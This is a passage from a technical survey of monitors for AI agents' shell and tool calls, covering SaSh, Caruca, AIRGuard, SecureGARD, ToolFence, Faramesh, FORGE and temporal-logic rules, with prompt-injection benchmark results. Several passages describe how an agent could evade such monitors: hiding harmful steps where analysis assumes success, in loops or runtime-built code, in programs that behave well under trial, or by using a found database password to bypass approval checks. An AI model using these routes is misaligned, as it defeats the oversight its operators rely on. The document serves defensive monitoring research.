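SaSh's most important limit for oversight is that it assumes things go well. Almost any command can fail, and almost any deletion is dangerous with some input. Even `rm a b c` has eight possible outcomes, since it might fail to delete any combination of the three files. If SaSh warned about every possible problem, it would warn about most deletions in most scripts, and programmers would stop reading the warnings.

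SaSh therefore treats each command as either succeeding completely or failing completely, and it considers failure only where the script reacts to it, as with the `&&` in the Steam script. If a script changes directory on one line and deletes files on the next, SaSh doesn't consider what happens if the directory change fails. It also reports a harmful deletion only if some branch makes it unavoidable. Somebody could start the Steam updater in a way that makes it delete all the users' home directories, but SaSh deliberately ignores such cases.

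These assumptions suit a programmer looking for mistakes, but an agent trying to get past a monitor can exploit every one of them. It could put the harmful part wherever the analysis assumes that nothing happens. For example, if SaSh can't tell how many times a loop will run, it examines only three rounds. If a script assembles text and then runs it as code, SaSh can follow that code only if it knows the whole text in advance. The published results don't include a test against anyone trying to deceive SaSh, so its detection rate for mistakes can't be used to estimate its detection rate for attacks.

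The results are more relevant when an agent makes an honest mistake. Six of the 61 scripts come from users' reports about Claude Code, including two in which it deleted the user's home directory. None of these scripts is longer than four lines. SaSh found all eight errors in them in at most 0.12 seconds per script, which is fast enough to check every command before it runs.

SaSh missed one error, and whether it counted as an error depended on what the user wanted. A second version of the Debian installer has an option that prints a list of required packages, but after printing the list, the script deleted the directory that the user had named. A script that deletes a directory the user names is usually doing what the user asked, so SaSh has no rule against it. Developers could mark such directories as critical, but SaSh would then warn about every script that is supposed to delete one.

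### Specifications from manuals and trial runs

The specifications in SaSh are handwritten and cover only a small set of commands. Writing more takes a lot of expert time, because options can change what a command does. `rm` alone does not delete a directory, but `rm -r` deletes it and everything inside. Handwritten specifications can also be wrong. In one tool for speeding up scripts, the specification for `grep`, which searches for text, said that it always processes each line separately, but with the option `-c` it counts the matching lines.

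Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025), in *Caruca*, automate the work in four steps:

1. A language model reads the command's manual and lists its options and the type of each argument, such as a path or a whole number. A program checks that the list has the right format, and the model gets up to three attempts.
2. Caruca generates many ways to call the command, with up to four options at a time, and combines them with different starting states. A path might lead to a file, an empty directory, a directory with something in it, or nothing.
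3. It runs every combination in a sandbox and records the system calls that concern files, as well as the differences in the file system afterwards.
4. It summarizes the records as conditions and effects. For `rm -r -f` with one path, the specification states that if the path leads to a file or directory, the path no longer exists afterwards and the command reports success.

Caruca uses the language model only to describe how to write a command, and determines what the command does from trial runs. This is sensible because a mistake by the model leads to missing or failed trials rather than an invented effect. Using GPT-4o, now an old model, Caruca described the syntax of 116 of 120 commands perfectly. For `rm` alone, it generates about 8.7 million combinations. The researchers measured or projected that, with at most two options at a time, it needs less than an hour for 103 of the 120 commands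 and about four days for `convert`, an image converter with many options.

Caruca's specifications were correct for 59 of the 60 commands that had handwritten specifications for comparison. The exception was Git, because Caruca doesn't create the repository that Git needs. Most of the handwritten specifications came from tools that make scripts faster, and describe matters such as whether a computer can split the work into parts. Only 18 came from Shseer, which, like SaSh, looks for harmful file operations. Caruca matched all 18, but this is a much smaller test of its use for finding harmful operations than the total of 60 suggests.

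Caruca counts a command as having side effects if it writes to a path that its arguments don't name. By this definition, `cp draft.txt final.txt` has none, because the command names both files, even though it may overwrite an existing `final.txt`. This definition is reasonable for deciding which commands can run in parallel, but a monitor that treated commands without side effects as harmless would let the agent overwrite files. The monitor should use the recorded file changes instead of the side-effect label.

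Lamprou and colleagues also checked how much real use the trials cover by comparing them with about 666,000 commands from scripts on GitHub. Caruca had run only 10% of these commands exactly as written. The share rises to 18% if any two paths of the same type count as the same, as do any two whole numbers. It reaches 98% if almost any text can replace any other and the number of arguments doesn't matter. That standard is very loose, and the researchers point out that it fails for commands such as `xargs`, whose arguments contain another command to run. If texts are interchangeable only for commands that mostly print or filter text, the share is about 35%.

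### Unknown programs, new versions and interpreters

When SaSh has no specification for a command, it uses an empty one and assumes the command changes nothing. This reduces needless warnings, but it is the wrong default for a monitor, which should treat an unknown program as a case it cannot judge.

Agents often run such programs, because software projects come with their own build scripts and tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tested coding agents on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a destructive side effect, such as deleting source files. In the hardest tasks, the effect was inside a compiled program or behind several layers of scripts, so the command's text gave little indication of it. Claude Code failed 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it translated the program back into readable code and asked the user before continuing. When the same agent worked through a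 file system that held its changes back for review, it prevented the damage in all 11 tasks.

Caruca could produce a specification for an unknown program if the program has a manual and there is time for trial runs. But trial runs can miss behavior that occurs only under untested conditions. In an example from Lamprou and colleagues, a version of `rm` writes an extra file whenever it receives exactly five arguments, and Caruca would miss this if it never tried five. Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables, the settings that programs read from the shell. A program written to deceive could behave well in every trial, and by Rice's theorem no general method can rule this out.

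A specification describes the version of a command that somebody tested. The same command can behave differently on Linux and macOS, and developers are rewriting some classic Unix tools in newer programming languages. Lamprou and colleagues suggest storing specifications under version control, like program code. A monitor would also have to check that the agent's machine has the version the specification describes, and repeat the trials after an update.

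**Interpreters.** The specification of a wrapper can refer to the command inside it. In SaSh, the effect of `sudo`, which runs a command with an administrator's permissions, is the effect of that command. This doesn't work for Python, because a Python program isn't a shell command. A specification that covered every possible Python program would have to state that Python may change any file. A monitor would need a separate analysis for Python and for each other language the agent can use.

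A language model could at least guess what a command without a specification will do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what a terminal will display after a command, including the consequences of earlier commands. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives models a similar task and instructs them to keep track of files that earlier commands created, changed or deleted. These models are meant to imitate environments for agents, so the instructions call for plausible file sizes and times. A monitor needs accurate predictions for a particular machine, and a plausible prediction can still be wrong about an important file.

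### Comparing two commands

SaSh roughly checks whether commands have equivalent effects to save time, although neither it nor Caruca was built to determine whether two commands are equivalent. After a branch, SaSh merges the two resulting states if they match in everything its model records. In an example from Lazarek and colleagues, a script writes either "1" or "2" to a file. SaSh's model doesn't include file contents, so the two states are identical in the model and SaSh continues with only one of them.

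This is policy-relative equivalence for a policy that depends mainly on which files exist. It is enough to show that moving a file has the same result as copying it and deleting the original. It is useless for rules about file contents, and much of a coding agent's work is changing those contents. Smoosh, Greenberg and Blatt's formal model of the shell, also leaves file contents out of its simulated file system.

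The comparison would also miss matches that are obvious from the text. SaSh replaces every file pattern with a new unknown value, so in its model two copies of `rm *.txt` would delete two separate unknowns, with nothing to show that they are the same. A monitor would therefore work better if it compared the text first and used predicted effects only when the texts differ.

Predicted effects are better suited to enforcing prohibitions, which only requires checking that a command's effects fall within what is allowed. SaSh's rule about critical paths already has this form. In 2025, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues proposed a tool that would check a downloaded script against a rule such as "don't read or change anything in this directory" before running it. If the check was inconclusive, a monitor would watch the script as it ran and stop it if necessary.

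To enforce a prohibition against an uncooperative agent, the monitor would have to reverse SaSh's assumptions and block a command if any possible value of the unknowns would lead to the forbidden effect. Lazarek and colleagues rejected this approach because it produces too many warnings. A monitor that checks a command just before it runs may produce fewer, because the monitor can look up the actual value of `STEAMROOT` instead of considering every possible one.

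Reusing an approval is harder because the monitor has to know all of a command's effects, and any effect missing from the specification could lead to a false match. But some narrow comparisons are possible. Caruca tests whether running a command on several files gives the same output as running it on each file in turn. This holds for `cat`, which prints files, so someone who has approved `cat a.txt b.txt` has in effect approved `cat a.txt` followed by `cat b.txt`. *hS* (2026), a system that speeds up scripts, runs commands out of order, observes their effects, and keeps the results only if those effects don't conflict. This shows that the commands don't interfere with each other, but not that they have the same effect.

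Even a perfect prediction of file changes wouldn't help in the case of customer 4711, because neither the `psql` command nor a request to the company's API changes a file on the agent's machine. In a model that records only files, the two count as the same action, but so does every other command that changes no local files.

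## Describing actions in one vocabulary across tools

To recognize that an SQL statement and an API request both delete customer 4711, a monitor has to describe them in the same terms. Several research systems therefore translate every tool call into a common record before they apply any rules. A company could then write one rule about deleting customer records instead of separate rules for the database tool, the API and the shell. If it added a new tool, it would have to define how the tool's calls translate into records, but could keep its existing rules.

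### What goes into a record

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks whether the user's task authorizes each tool call. For each call, the guard records a capability from a fixed list, the target, the expected effect, and the source that led the agent to propose the action, such as the user's request or a web page. Outsiders can plant instructions in material that an agent reads, so the guard lets the agent use information from a web page but doesn't accept the page as authorization for an action.

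*SecureGARD* assigns each tool call to an action class and records its effects, the roles of its parameters, and its context. Rules refer to the class, so they apply to every tool in it. For example, sending an email requires a verified recipient, whichever email tool the agent uses. If the agent hasn't verified the recipient, the email waits while the agent looks up the address.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a language model to label each tool in advance. The model reads the tool's description and parameters and returns an operation, an effect label such as `READ`, `FINANCIAL` or `DELETE`, and a list of sensitive parameters. Another model call turns the user's request into specific permissions, and an ordinary program checks each tool call against them. For instance, permission to pay the company BillPay $100 doesn't cover paying anyone else $100.

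Fatmi's Faramesh has the most detailed record. A program fills in default values, replaces synonyms with standard terms, puts the fields in a fixed order, and computes a hash of the result.

| | AIRGuard | *SecureGARD* | ToolFence | Faramesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | Capability | Action class | Operation and effect label | Operation |
| What it acts on | Target | Parameters and their roles | Parameters, with the sensitive ones marked | Target system, resource and parameters |
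| What it changes | Expected effect | Effects | Effect label | Scope of impact |
| Circumstances | Source that prompted the action | Context, including where each value came from | Where each sensitive value must come from | Actor and context |

The last row helps a monitor decide whether to permit an action, but it complicates comparisons. If the idea to delete customer 4711 comes from a user's request in one session and from a suggestion on a web page in another, AIRGuard produces different records for the same deletion. This suits AIRGuard's purpose, since only the deletion the user requested should go ahead. Someone counting deletions in a log would have to ignore the source.

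ToolFence doesn't match calls across tools. Each permission names a tool, so permission to delete a customer through the API doesn't cover the same deletion through the database tool, even if both tools are labeled `DELETE`. This is fairly harmless, because ToolFence refuses or reviews every action that lacks a permission. A system that blocks only listed actions would allow the deletion through the database tool if its list included only the API call.

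### Customer 4711 in AIRGuard's record

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove customer 4711. The table shows how AIRGuard's four fields might apply to the three routes. The entries are illustrative, since Qin and colleagues don't discuss this case.

| Field | SQL statement | API request | `psql` command in the shell | What a person or model must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Delete a record | Delete a record | Delete a record, or run a program | Which label fits each call |
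| Target | Row 4711 in `customers` | Customer 4711 | Row 4711 in the database that `psql` connects to | Whether all three mean the same customer |
| Expected effect | The row disappears | The customer disappears, perhaps with subscriptions | The row disappears | Which side effects to include |
| Source | The user's request | The user's request | The user's request | What led the agent to propose the action |

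Whoever connects a tool to the guard has to choose its capability label. The shell command is hard to label. In Qin and colleagues' case studies, running a script requires an execution capability, separate from those for reading and writing. If the guard treated `psql` the same way, the shell command and the SQL statement would have different records, even though the database receives the same text from both.

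To record the target of each action, somebody has to know whether `/v1/customers/4711` and row 4711 refer to the same customer. They do only if the API uses the same database and numbering as the agent's database tool. If the database tool connects to a test copy and the API to the live system, only the API request deletes a real customer's record.

The **expected effect** needs to include every consequence that any rule might depend on, because all policies share the same record. If the API request's record leaves out the canceled subscription, a rule about subscriptions can't use it. But including the subscription makes the record differ from the SQL statement's. Policy-relative equivalence avoids this dilemma by letting each policy determine which consequences count. With a shared record, each rule should compare only the fields it uses, which a single hash of the whole record doesn't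 allow.

**Source.** The user asked for the removal, but the agent may have found the number 4711 in a document. AIRGuard records whichever source "most directly caused" the proposal. Identifying that source requires knowing why the language model made the call, which is often unclear even when its full input is available.

Once a person or model has made these judgments, a program can easily compare the records. But the comparison can be wrong if a judgment is wrong. For example, a mistake about the target could make deleting a test record match deleting a real customer's record.

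### Faramesh's claim about equivalent actions

Fatmi makes the strongest claim about sameness, that a proper implementation must give identical records to any two proposals with equivalent effects. He works for The Faramesh Labs, the company building the system.

A program that gave every action the same record would meet this requirement, so an implementation must also give different actions different records. Fatmi adds that any change in meaning produces a different record. No implementation can do both for actions written in a general-purpose programming language, because no algorithm can compute canonical forms for the behavior of such programs.

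His evidence covers much less. The three email requests in his printed example all use the same tool and differ only in trivial details. A repeatability test produced the same hash in all 10,000 runs. This shows that the program is consistent, which matters for an audit, but a program that ignored its input would also have passed.

Fatmi does give examples that cross tools, but he asserts the result instead of measuring it. In one, three proposals have the same record:

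- the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production"
- a call to a tool named `deploy`
- a request with the action `release`

Someone must already have decided that "deploy" and "release" mean the same thing. Many software teams use "deploy" for installing new code and "release" for making it available to customers. For those teams, the shared record would wrongly treat two different actions as the same, and an approval to install code would also cover releasing it to customers. The three proposals also omit the service's version, so requests made a week apart could install different code under the same hash.

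Another example treats `billing` and `svc_billing` as one service, assuming the system has a reliable list of aliases. Such a list is domain knowledge that someone has to supply and update. Fatmi argues elsewhere against building domain-specific interpretation into the program that creates the records, because it would make decisions harder to reproduce. But the examples seem to need some of that interpretation.

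Fatmi specifies a workload that could test whether variants of an action receive the same record. It has 10,000 actions with six variants each, including variants in another tool's format. His results cover matters such as speed and the system's decisions, but they don't include how often the variants of an action received the same record. Another test found that differently worded agent outputs always led to the same decision, but it used only outputs that already mapped to the same record. Fatmi writes that canonicalization enforces "syntactic and structural equivalence, not semantic truth", which describes his evidence better than the requirement does.

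### What the security tests measured

Fatmi tested Faramesh on artificially generated requests, while in tests of the other three systems, language models carried out tasks with tools. But those tests measured resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Each test counted how often the attacker achieved a goal and how often the agent completed ordinary tasks without an attack. The table gives selected results, with the figure for an unprotected agent first.

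| System and model | Test | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | AgentTrap: 91 attacks through add-on skills and scripts, 50 ordinary tasks | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| AIRGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DTAP-150: 100 malicious and 50 ordinary tasks in areas such as finance and law | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
| *SecureGARD*, GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo: office, banking, chat and travel tools | 27.3% → 0% | 67.4% → 58.8% |
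| *SecureGARD*, Qwen3.8-Flash | AgentDyn: changing environments with unfamiliar tools | 2.2% → 0% | 73.3% → 26.7% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

All three systems make agents harder to hijack, with drawbacks that range from negligible to severe. But the figures don't show how well the records work on their own, because each system combines them with other defenses. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, *SecureGARD* stopped all 477 attacks. In 421 of these runs, an earlier stage had altered some of the material the agent read. The agent proposed an action in line with the attack in only 38 runs, whereas about 130 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. Most of the protection therefore took effect before there was a harmful action to check. The system carried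 out actions in line with the attack in 26 runs, but none of them achieved the attacker's goal.

Removing one component at a time gives better evidence. Without the shared representation, SecureGARD's completion rate fell by 34.1 percentage points on ordinary tasks and by 29.3 points on the user's tasks under attack. The representation is clearly important to the system, but these results don't show that equivalent calls receive the same representation. Removing it also leaves the rules about action classes with nothing to apply to.

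The closest evidence is a test in which 24 rules learned automatically from AgentDojo were applied unchanged to ASB, which has different tools. The attack success rate on ASB fell from 4.3% to 0%, and the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as without the rules. The rules could help only if the system had assigned at least some of ASB's tools to suitable classes, but the paper doesn't explain how the system assigns them or measure how often the assignment is right.

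Li and colleagues don't test the accuracy of their model's labels either, but they do show that matching the kind of action is far from enough. They tested 285 unauthorized proposals, many of them constructed to break a particular check. A rule that checked only the tool accepted 254. Adding checks on the origin of values, the stage of the workflow and the number of uses reduced this to five, and the system still accepted every legitimate proposal. In all five remaining cases, the attacker's account number appeared in the user's own request, so its origin looked legitimate.

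The only such comparison for AIRGuard is between the full guard and a version that just puts its policy in the model's instructions. On DTAP-150 with GPT-5.4-mini, the instructions reduced successful attacks from 22% to 17%, and the full guard reduced them to 4%. This is good evidence for enforcing rules outside the model, but it doesn't show how much the record contributes.

A direct test would run the same deletion through several tools, add similar but different actions, such as deleting customer 4712, and count how often the records match. None of the four papers reports such a test.

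### Why a fixed vocabulary helps

A shared vocabulary can replace a comparison that no algorithm can always get right with one that is easy:

1. Developers give the agent a fixed set of tools, each with a few named fields.
2. A person or model labels each tool once and determines what its fields mean.
3. When the agent calls a tool, a program copies the values into the record and puts them in a standard form, as in JSON normalization.
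4. Two actions are equivalent if the relevant fields of their records are identical.

The program never has to predict what arbitrary code would do. The work also grows slowly as tools are added. For 50 tools, someone has to write 50 labels, whereas writing a comparison rule for each pair would take 1,225 rules.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that deciding in advance helps. In a test with Llama3.3-70B, 7.0% of attacks succeeded when a language model judged every call separately. This method required 2.8 judgments per task and made the agent take 3.6 times as long. With ToolFence, 5.1% of attacks succeeded, and the agent took 1.8 times as long, with 0.9 judgments per task. Part of this improvement comes from reusing earlier judgments, so the labels don't explain all of it.

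One capability label per tool is enough when every call does the same kind of thing, as with a tool that can only delete a customer by number. But a shell can display a file, delete a database or start another program. If every shell command is labeled "run a program", reading `notes.txt` and deleting customer 4711 look like the same kind of action. To label them differently, the monitor must determine what each command does, so it still has to solve the problems of expansion, normalization and effect prediction before it has any records to compare.

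Tools that send arbitrary SQL statements or web requests need a label for each statement or request, since the same tool can look up a customer or delete one. A monitor can often tell these apart by the verb, but a trigger or stored procedure can hide other effects. Qin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in AIRGuard, which can't enforce its policy on side effects hidden inside a tool's server or on generated code that runs outside the guard.

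Most of the published results come from the easy end of this range. SecureGARD and ToolFence both used AgentDojo, which offers tools for specific jobs, such as sending money or booking a hotel. The results are therefore much more relevant to office assistants with a fixed set of functions than to coding agents. AIRGuard's tests are closer to coding work because they include helper scripts and file operations.

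### Narrow tools and high-risk classes

Defenders of a shared vocabulary can reply that developers don't have to give agents a shell. Developers could instead provide a tool called `remove_customer` that accepts only a customer number, and label it once. If the agent needs a shell, the monitor can class every shell command as high-risk and block it, ask the user, or run it in a sandbox.

A case from AgentTrap shows that the second approach can work well. An agent was preparing a presentation with an add-on whose helper script would have inserted a hidden note. AIRGuard blocked the script because the task didn't include permission to execute programs, so it didn't need to determine what the script would do. Two rival defenses allowed the script, and the note ended up in the presentation.

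For the same reason, it would also have blocked a harmless script, and in this case the agent told the user that it couldn't finish the task. Across four models, AIRGuard lowered the completion rate on ordinary DTAP-150 tasks by 11 to 18 percentage points. On AgentTrap the drop was at most 4 points, so the loss depends heavily on the kind of work. The guard also has to detect danger in actions that the task permits. Of the 17 AgentTrap attacks that succeeded against AIRGuard with two GPT models, 11 did so because it didn't classify the decisive action as risky.

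Taking tools away can reduce task completion much more. *SecureGARD* includes a comparison with Tool Filter, a defense that restricts which tools the agent can use. With Qwen3.8-Flash, Tool Filter reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 87.3% to 53.1% on AgentDojo and from 73.3% to zero on AgentDyn, where tasks change as the agent works. Well-designed narrow tools should do better, because they replace the functions the agent loses. But someone has to anticipate every function the agent will need, which is feasible for a customer service desk and much harder for software development.

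A system can reduce this problem by granting further permissions during a task. In ToolFence, an isolated language model reviews requests for permissions that the original plan left out. When Li and colleagues turned off this review, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% for an agent with no protection. Attacks succeeded about as often as before. However, the review again relies on a model to judge individual cases, and Li and colleagues report that an attacker who spreads instructions over many records can get the reviewer to grant too many permissions.

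Developers can also leave the agent its shell and restrict what the shell can reach. In Faramesh, the program that carries out an action accepts only requests with a signed approval tied to the hash of the record. In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool and none of 10,000 calls through a different software library succeeded without an approval. On a broader measure, about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid approval even in normal operation, which Fatmi attributes to faults and malformed requests that he introduced on purpose.

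With this arrangement, the database rejects any deletion without an approval, so the monitor doesn't have to recognize every shell command that could delete customer 4711. This works only if every route to the database goes through the check. An agent that finds the database password in a configuration file could connect with `psql` and avoid the check. The arrangement also does little to protect files on the agent's own machine, which the shell can usually delete without another program's approval.

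## Several calls that add up to one action

Agents often need several tool calls for what a person would describe as one action. Suppose a user wants a report in a folder called `reports`. The agent can write the file there directly, or write it in `drafts` and then move it. Both routes leave the same file in the same place, but neither call in the second route is equivalent to the single call in the first. A monitor has to compare sequences of calls to recognize that the two routes lead to the same result.

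### Three definitions for sequences

A sequence of calls takes the system from a starting state, through any intermediate states, to a final state. Two sequences that begin in the same state can be the same in at least three ways.

| Relation | Two sequences are equivalent when | Example of an equivalent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same net change | They end in the same state | Writing the report directly, and writing it in `drafts` and moving it |
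| Same intermediate states | They pass through the same set of states | Writing the report, with or without listing the folder afterwards |
| Same trace | Swapping neighboring independent steps turns one into the other | Writing a report and then a summary, and writing them in reverse order |

The two routes to the report make the same net change, provided the policy ignores details such as timestamps. Their intermediate states differ, because only the longer route passes through a state with a file in `drafts`. Their traces also differ, since reordering can't turn one step into two.

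Sequences with the same trace have the same net change, but they can pass through different states. After the agent's first write, either only the report or only the summary exists, depending on which it wrote first. Sequences can also pass through the same set of states but have different net changes. Suppose one agent makes a private folder public, and another makes it public and then private again. Both sequences include a private state and a public state, but only the first leaves the folder public. A monitor that compares intermediate states should therefore compare the final states too.

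Traces in this sense are called Mazurkiewicz traces, after the computer scientist Antoni Mazurkiewicz, and researchers use them to study programs whose parts run in parallel. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) defines them using a list of pairs of independent actions. All other pairs are dependent, including each action paired with itself. *Resourceful Traces for Commuting Processes* (2025) gives a typical reason for dependence, which is that two actions write to the same location.

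Leucker's example has three actions, *a*, *b* and *d*, where only *a* and *b* are independent of each other. Suppose *a* adds a line to the report, *b* adds a line to the summary, and *d* backs up both files. Two sequences have the same trace exactly when, for every group of mutually dependent actions, removing all other actions leaves the same sequence in both.

| Sequence | Only *a* and *d* | Only *b* and *d* |
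|---|---|---|
| *a b d a b* | *a d a* | *b d b* |
| *b a d a b* | *a d a* | *b d b* |
| *a d a b b* | *a d a* | *d b b* |

The sequences *abdab* and *badab* have the same trace, but *adabb* has a different one because its backup contains no line of the summary.

This test is fast, and it avoids the undecidability of program equivalence because somebody has already decided which actions are independent. For shell commands, that decision requires knowing which files each command reads and writes. It can also depend on the policy. For example, two emails to the same customer reach the same inbox in either order, but the order may matter to the customer.

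### When the intermediate state matters

Suppose the report is confidential and everyone in the company can read the `reports` folder. One agent writes the report there and then restricts access to the manager. Another restricts access while the file is in a private `drafts` folder and then moves it to `reports`. The file ends up in the same place with the same permissions, but in the first case anyone in the company could have read or copied it between the two calls. The sequences are equivalent for a rule about final permissions, but not for a rule about who could have read the report.

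The longer route also helps keep colleagues from opening a half-written report. Writing a long file takes time, but moving a finished file within the same file system normally makes it appear all at once. A monitor in the agent software would miss the half-written state because it occurs within a single call, so the intermediate states a monitor can compare depend on how closely it watches.

In customer service, an agent can also reach the right final state by the wrong procedure. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) studied this in *POLICYGUIDE* using τ²-bench, a test in which agents help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They wrote a checklist for the phone company's procedures, such as identifying the customer first and diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it. An unguided GPT 5.4 agent completed every applicable step in the right order in only 35.4% of the runs where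 it achieved the right outcome.

Such violations aren't always serious. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) found in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that 97% to 99% of successful τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.7, an old model, broke a rule against sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Most customers would not mind this, though they would object if the agent changed their account without checking who was asking.

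### Why checking one call at a time is not enough

The call that moves `report.txt` into `reports` has the same text whether the report contains sales totals or customers' tax numbers. To tell these cases apart, the monitor needs a record of what the agent read and wrote earlier. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) make the same point about email in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. An email based on a public document is harmless, but the same tool may leak data if the agent has read both a secret file and a document that an outsider could have tampered with.

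Kang and colleagues prove when it is enough to check only certain calls, such as those that change data. They call an unfinished sequence valid if the agent can still complete it in line with the policy, and they call a step that makes this impossible a first deviation. A monitor that never errs and can block any step it checks keeps every sequence valid if and only if it checks every possible first deviation before it happens. If the monitor skips one, the agent can take that step, and nothing the agent does later will make the sequence valid again.

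Checking only account changes is therefore enough for the rule "identify the customer before changing the account", because the agent first breaks that rule when it changes the account. The monitor still has to remember whether the agent identified the customer. Checking only account changes is not enough for "diagnose the fault before giving instructions", because the agent could break that rule with an ordinary message. Kang and colleagues classed 54% of the phone company's requirements as ordered procedures of this kind, but under 5% of the airline's and the shop's.

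Coding projects have similar rules. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that 64 popular projects provide for coding agents. Of the 1,361 rules in these files, 29% depended on a single event, such as one command, and 16% depended on several events, as in "run tests before committing". The rest concerned the contents of files or the agent's reasoning and style. Of the 64 projects, 81% had at least one rule that depended on several events.

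To enforce rules about several events, a monitor has to remember some of the following between calls.

| What the monitor remembers | A later call that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Files written | Running a script that the agent wrote three calls earlier |
| Variables set | `cat "$F"`, in a shell that stays open between calls |
| Data read | Sending an email after reading customer records |
| Approvals and results | Committing code after the tests have passed |
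| Counts and totals | Issuing a refund when the day's total is close to a limit |

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that records the inputs and outputs of each call. It also queries the tools' current state, because some facts are easier to look up than to keep track of. Before an agent opens an order, Agent-C checks that the order belongs to the customer the agent identified.

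### Automata and temporal logic

For many rules, the monitor can use a finite automaton instead of keeping the full history. The automaton switches between a fixed number of states as events occur, as in Schneider's example of reading a file and sending a message. The rule "run tests before committing" needs only two states if it means that the tests must have passed since the last edit.

| Current state | After an edit | After the tests pass | If the agent tries to commit |
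|---|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Not tested | Tested | Block |
| Tested | Not tested | Tested | Allow |

A monitor that remembered only whether the tests had ever passed would allow a commit after further, untested edits.

Temporal logic is a compact way to write such rules. It adds operators to ordinary logic, including G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("next") and U ("until"). In an example from Xiao and colleagues, an agent may issue refunds only after an approval and only up to $42. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if ... then", the rule is

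`(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)`

The left half of the formula allows no refund until an approval occurs, and the right half limits every refund to $42. A standard method turns any such formula into an automaton. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after the approval, the refund would violate the right half, so ContrAgent, the system Xiao and colleagues built, blocks the call.

A rule that something must eventually happen, such as `G(refund → F confirmation)`, can't fail until the session ends. ContrAgent reminds the agent of open obligations at the end of the session and records a violation if the agent doesn't fulfill them. If the rule uses X instead of F, the confirmation must be the agent's next action after the refund, and ContrAgent blocks anything else.

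When several agents work in parallel, the order of events in the log may be an accident of timing. Leucker therefore constructs monitors that give the same verdict on every sequence with the same trace. If a rule nests "until" operators, the size of the monitor can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, so the method is practical only for simple rules.

Palumbo and colleagues instead record which events could have influenced which others. An event can influence a later one if the same agent produced both, or if an agent received a message or tool result before it acted. Their system, FORGE, follows these links back from a proposed action. A rule can then forbid an email if a secret file could have influenced it, however many steps lie between them. FORGE guarantees that agents obey its rules if it intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect and if its record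 of events and influences is accurate.

Rules about sequences still depend on recognizing individual steps, such as which commands run the tests and which make a commit. In ActPlane, an agent identifies these commands by reading the project's files. A rule that names one program doesn't match a different program that does the same job, though ActPlane can still observe the second program's file and network operations.

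### What the tests found

The table gives one main result for each of four systems.

| System and model | What the test measured | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuide, GPT 5.4 | τ²-bench tasks completed in all four attempts | 42% | 62% |
| ContrAgent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Forbidden customer requests correctly blocked | 32% | 98% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Conformance to rules in retail and airline tasks | 77.4% | 100% |
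| FORGE | Successful prompt injections on AgentDojo | 14.1% | 0.9% |

Agent-C's 100% follows from its design, since it lets no call through that breaks its rules. The share of tasks that the agent completed while obeying the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2%, so the agent usually found a permitted way to continue. ContrAgent's 98% is also unsurprising, because Xiao and colleagues derived its rules from the same written procedures that the test uses. Comparing ContrAgent with a second language model that judged every call is more useful. Both achieved 98%, but the share of permitted requests completed fell from 91% to 24% with the second model and only to 90% with ContrAgent.

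PolicyGuide turns a company's policy into a graph of steps, and a separate language model tracks which step the agent is on. Most of the improvement was on the phone company's tasks, where the share completed in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%. On the shop's tasks it rose by only two points, which could be chance. On 40 of the phone company's tasks, the unguided agent scored 25%. Adding only the graph raised this to 32.5%, and adding a tracker that used the plain policy raised it to 35%. Using the tracker with the graph raised it to 67.5%, so the tracker helped much more when the policy was clearly structured.

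In these tests, PolicyGuide only advised the agent. It stopped the first unauthorized change after each user message, but an agent that ignored the advice and immediately repeated the call would succeed. PolicyGuide is therefore well suited to helping a cooperative agent follow the rules, but it does little to stop one that is trying to break them.

FORGE's protection reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. On the airline tasks in τ²-bench, however, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%, probably because blocking a mistake there often helped the agent recover.

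In tests on 190 coding runs, ActPlane detected 77% of rule violations, while three monitors that checked only tool calls detected 34% to 40%. The difference was largest when the forbidden operation happened inside a program that the agent had started. ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of 76 runs that obeyed the rules, mostly because a rule was too broad. The agent went on to comply after 98% of detected violations when ActPlane explained what the agent had done wrong, but after only 31% when it gave no explanation.

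A well-designed rule still fails if the events it depends on are missing from the log. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded AgentDojo runs through a temporal-logic monitor, with rules such as "no payment without an earlier approval". The monitor flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, it flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rule flagged every payment, as a simple list of risky actions would have done.

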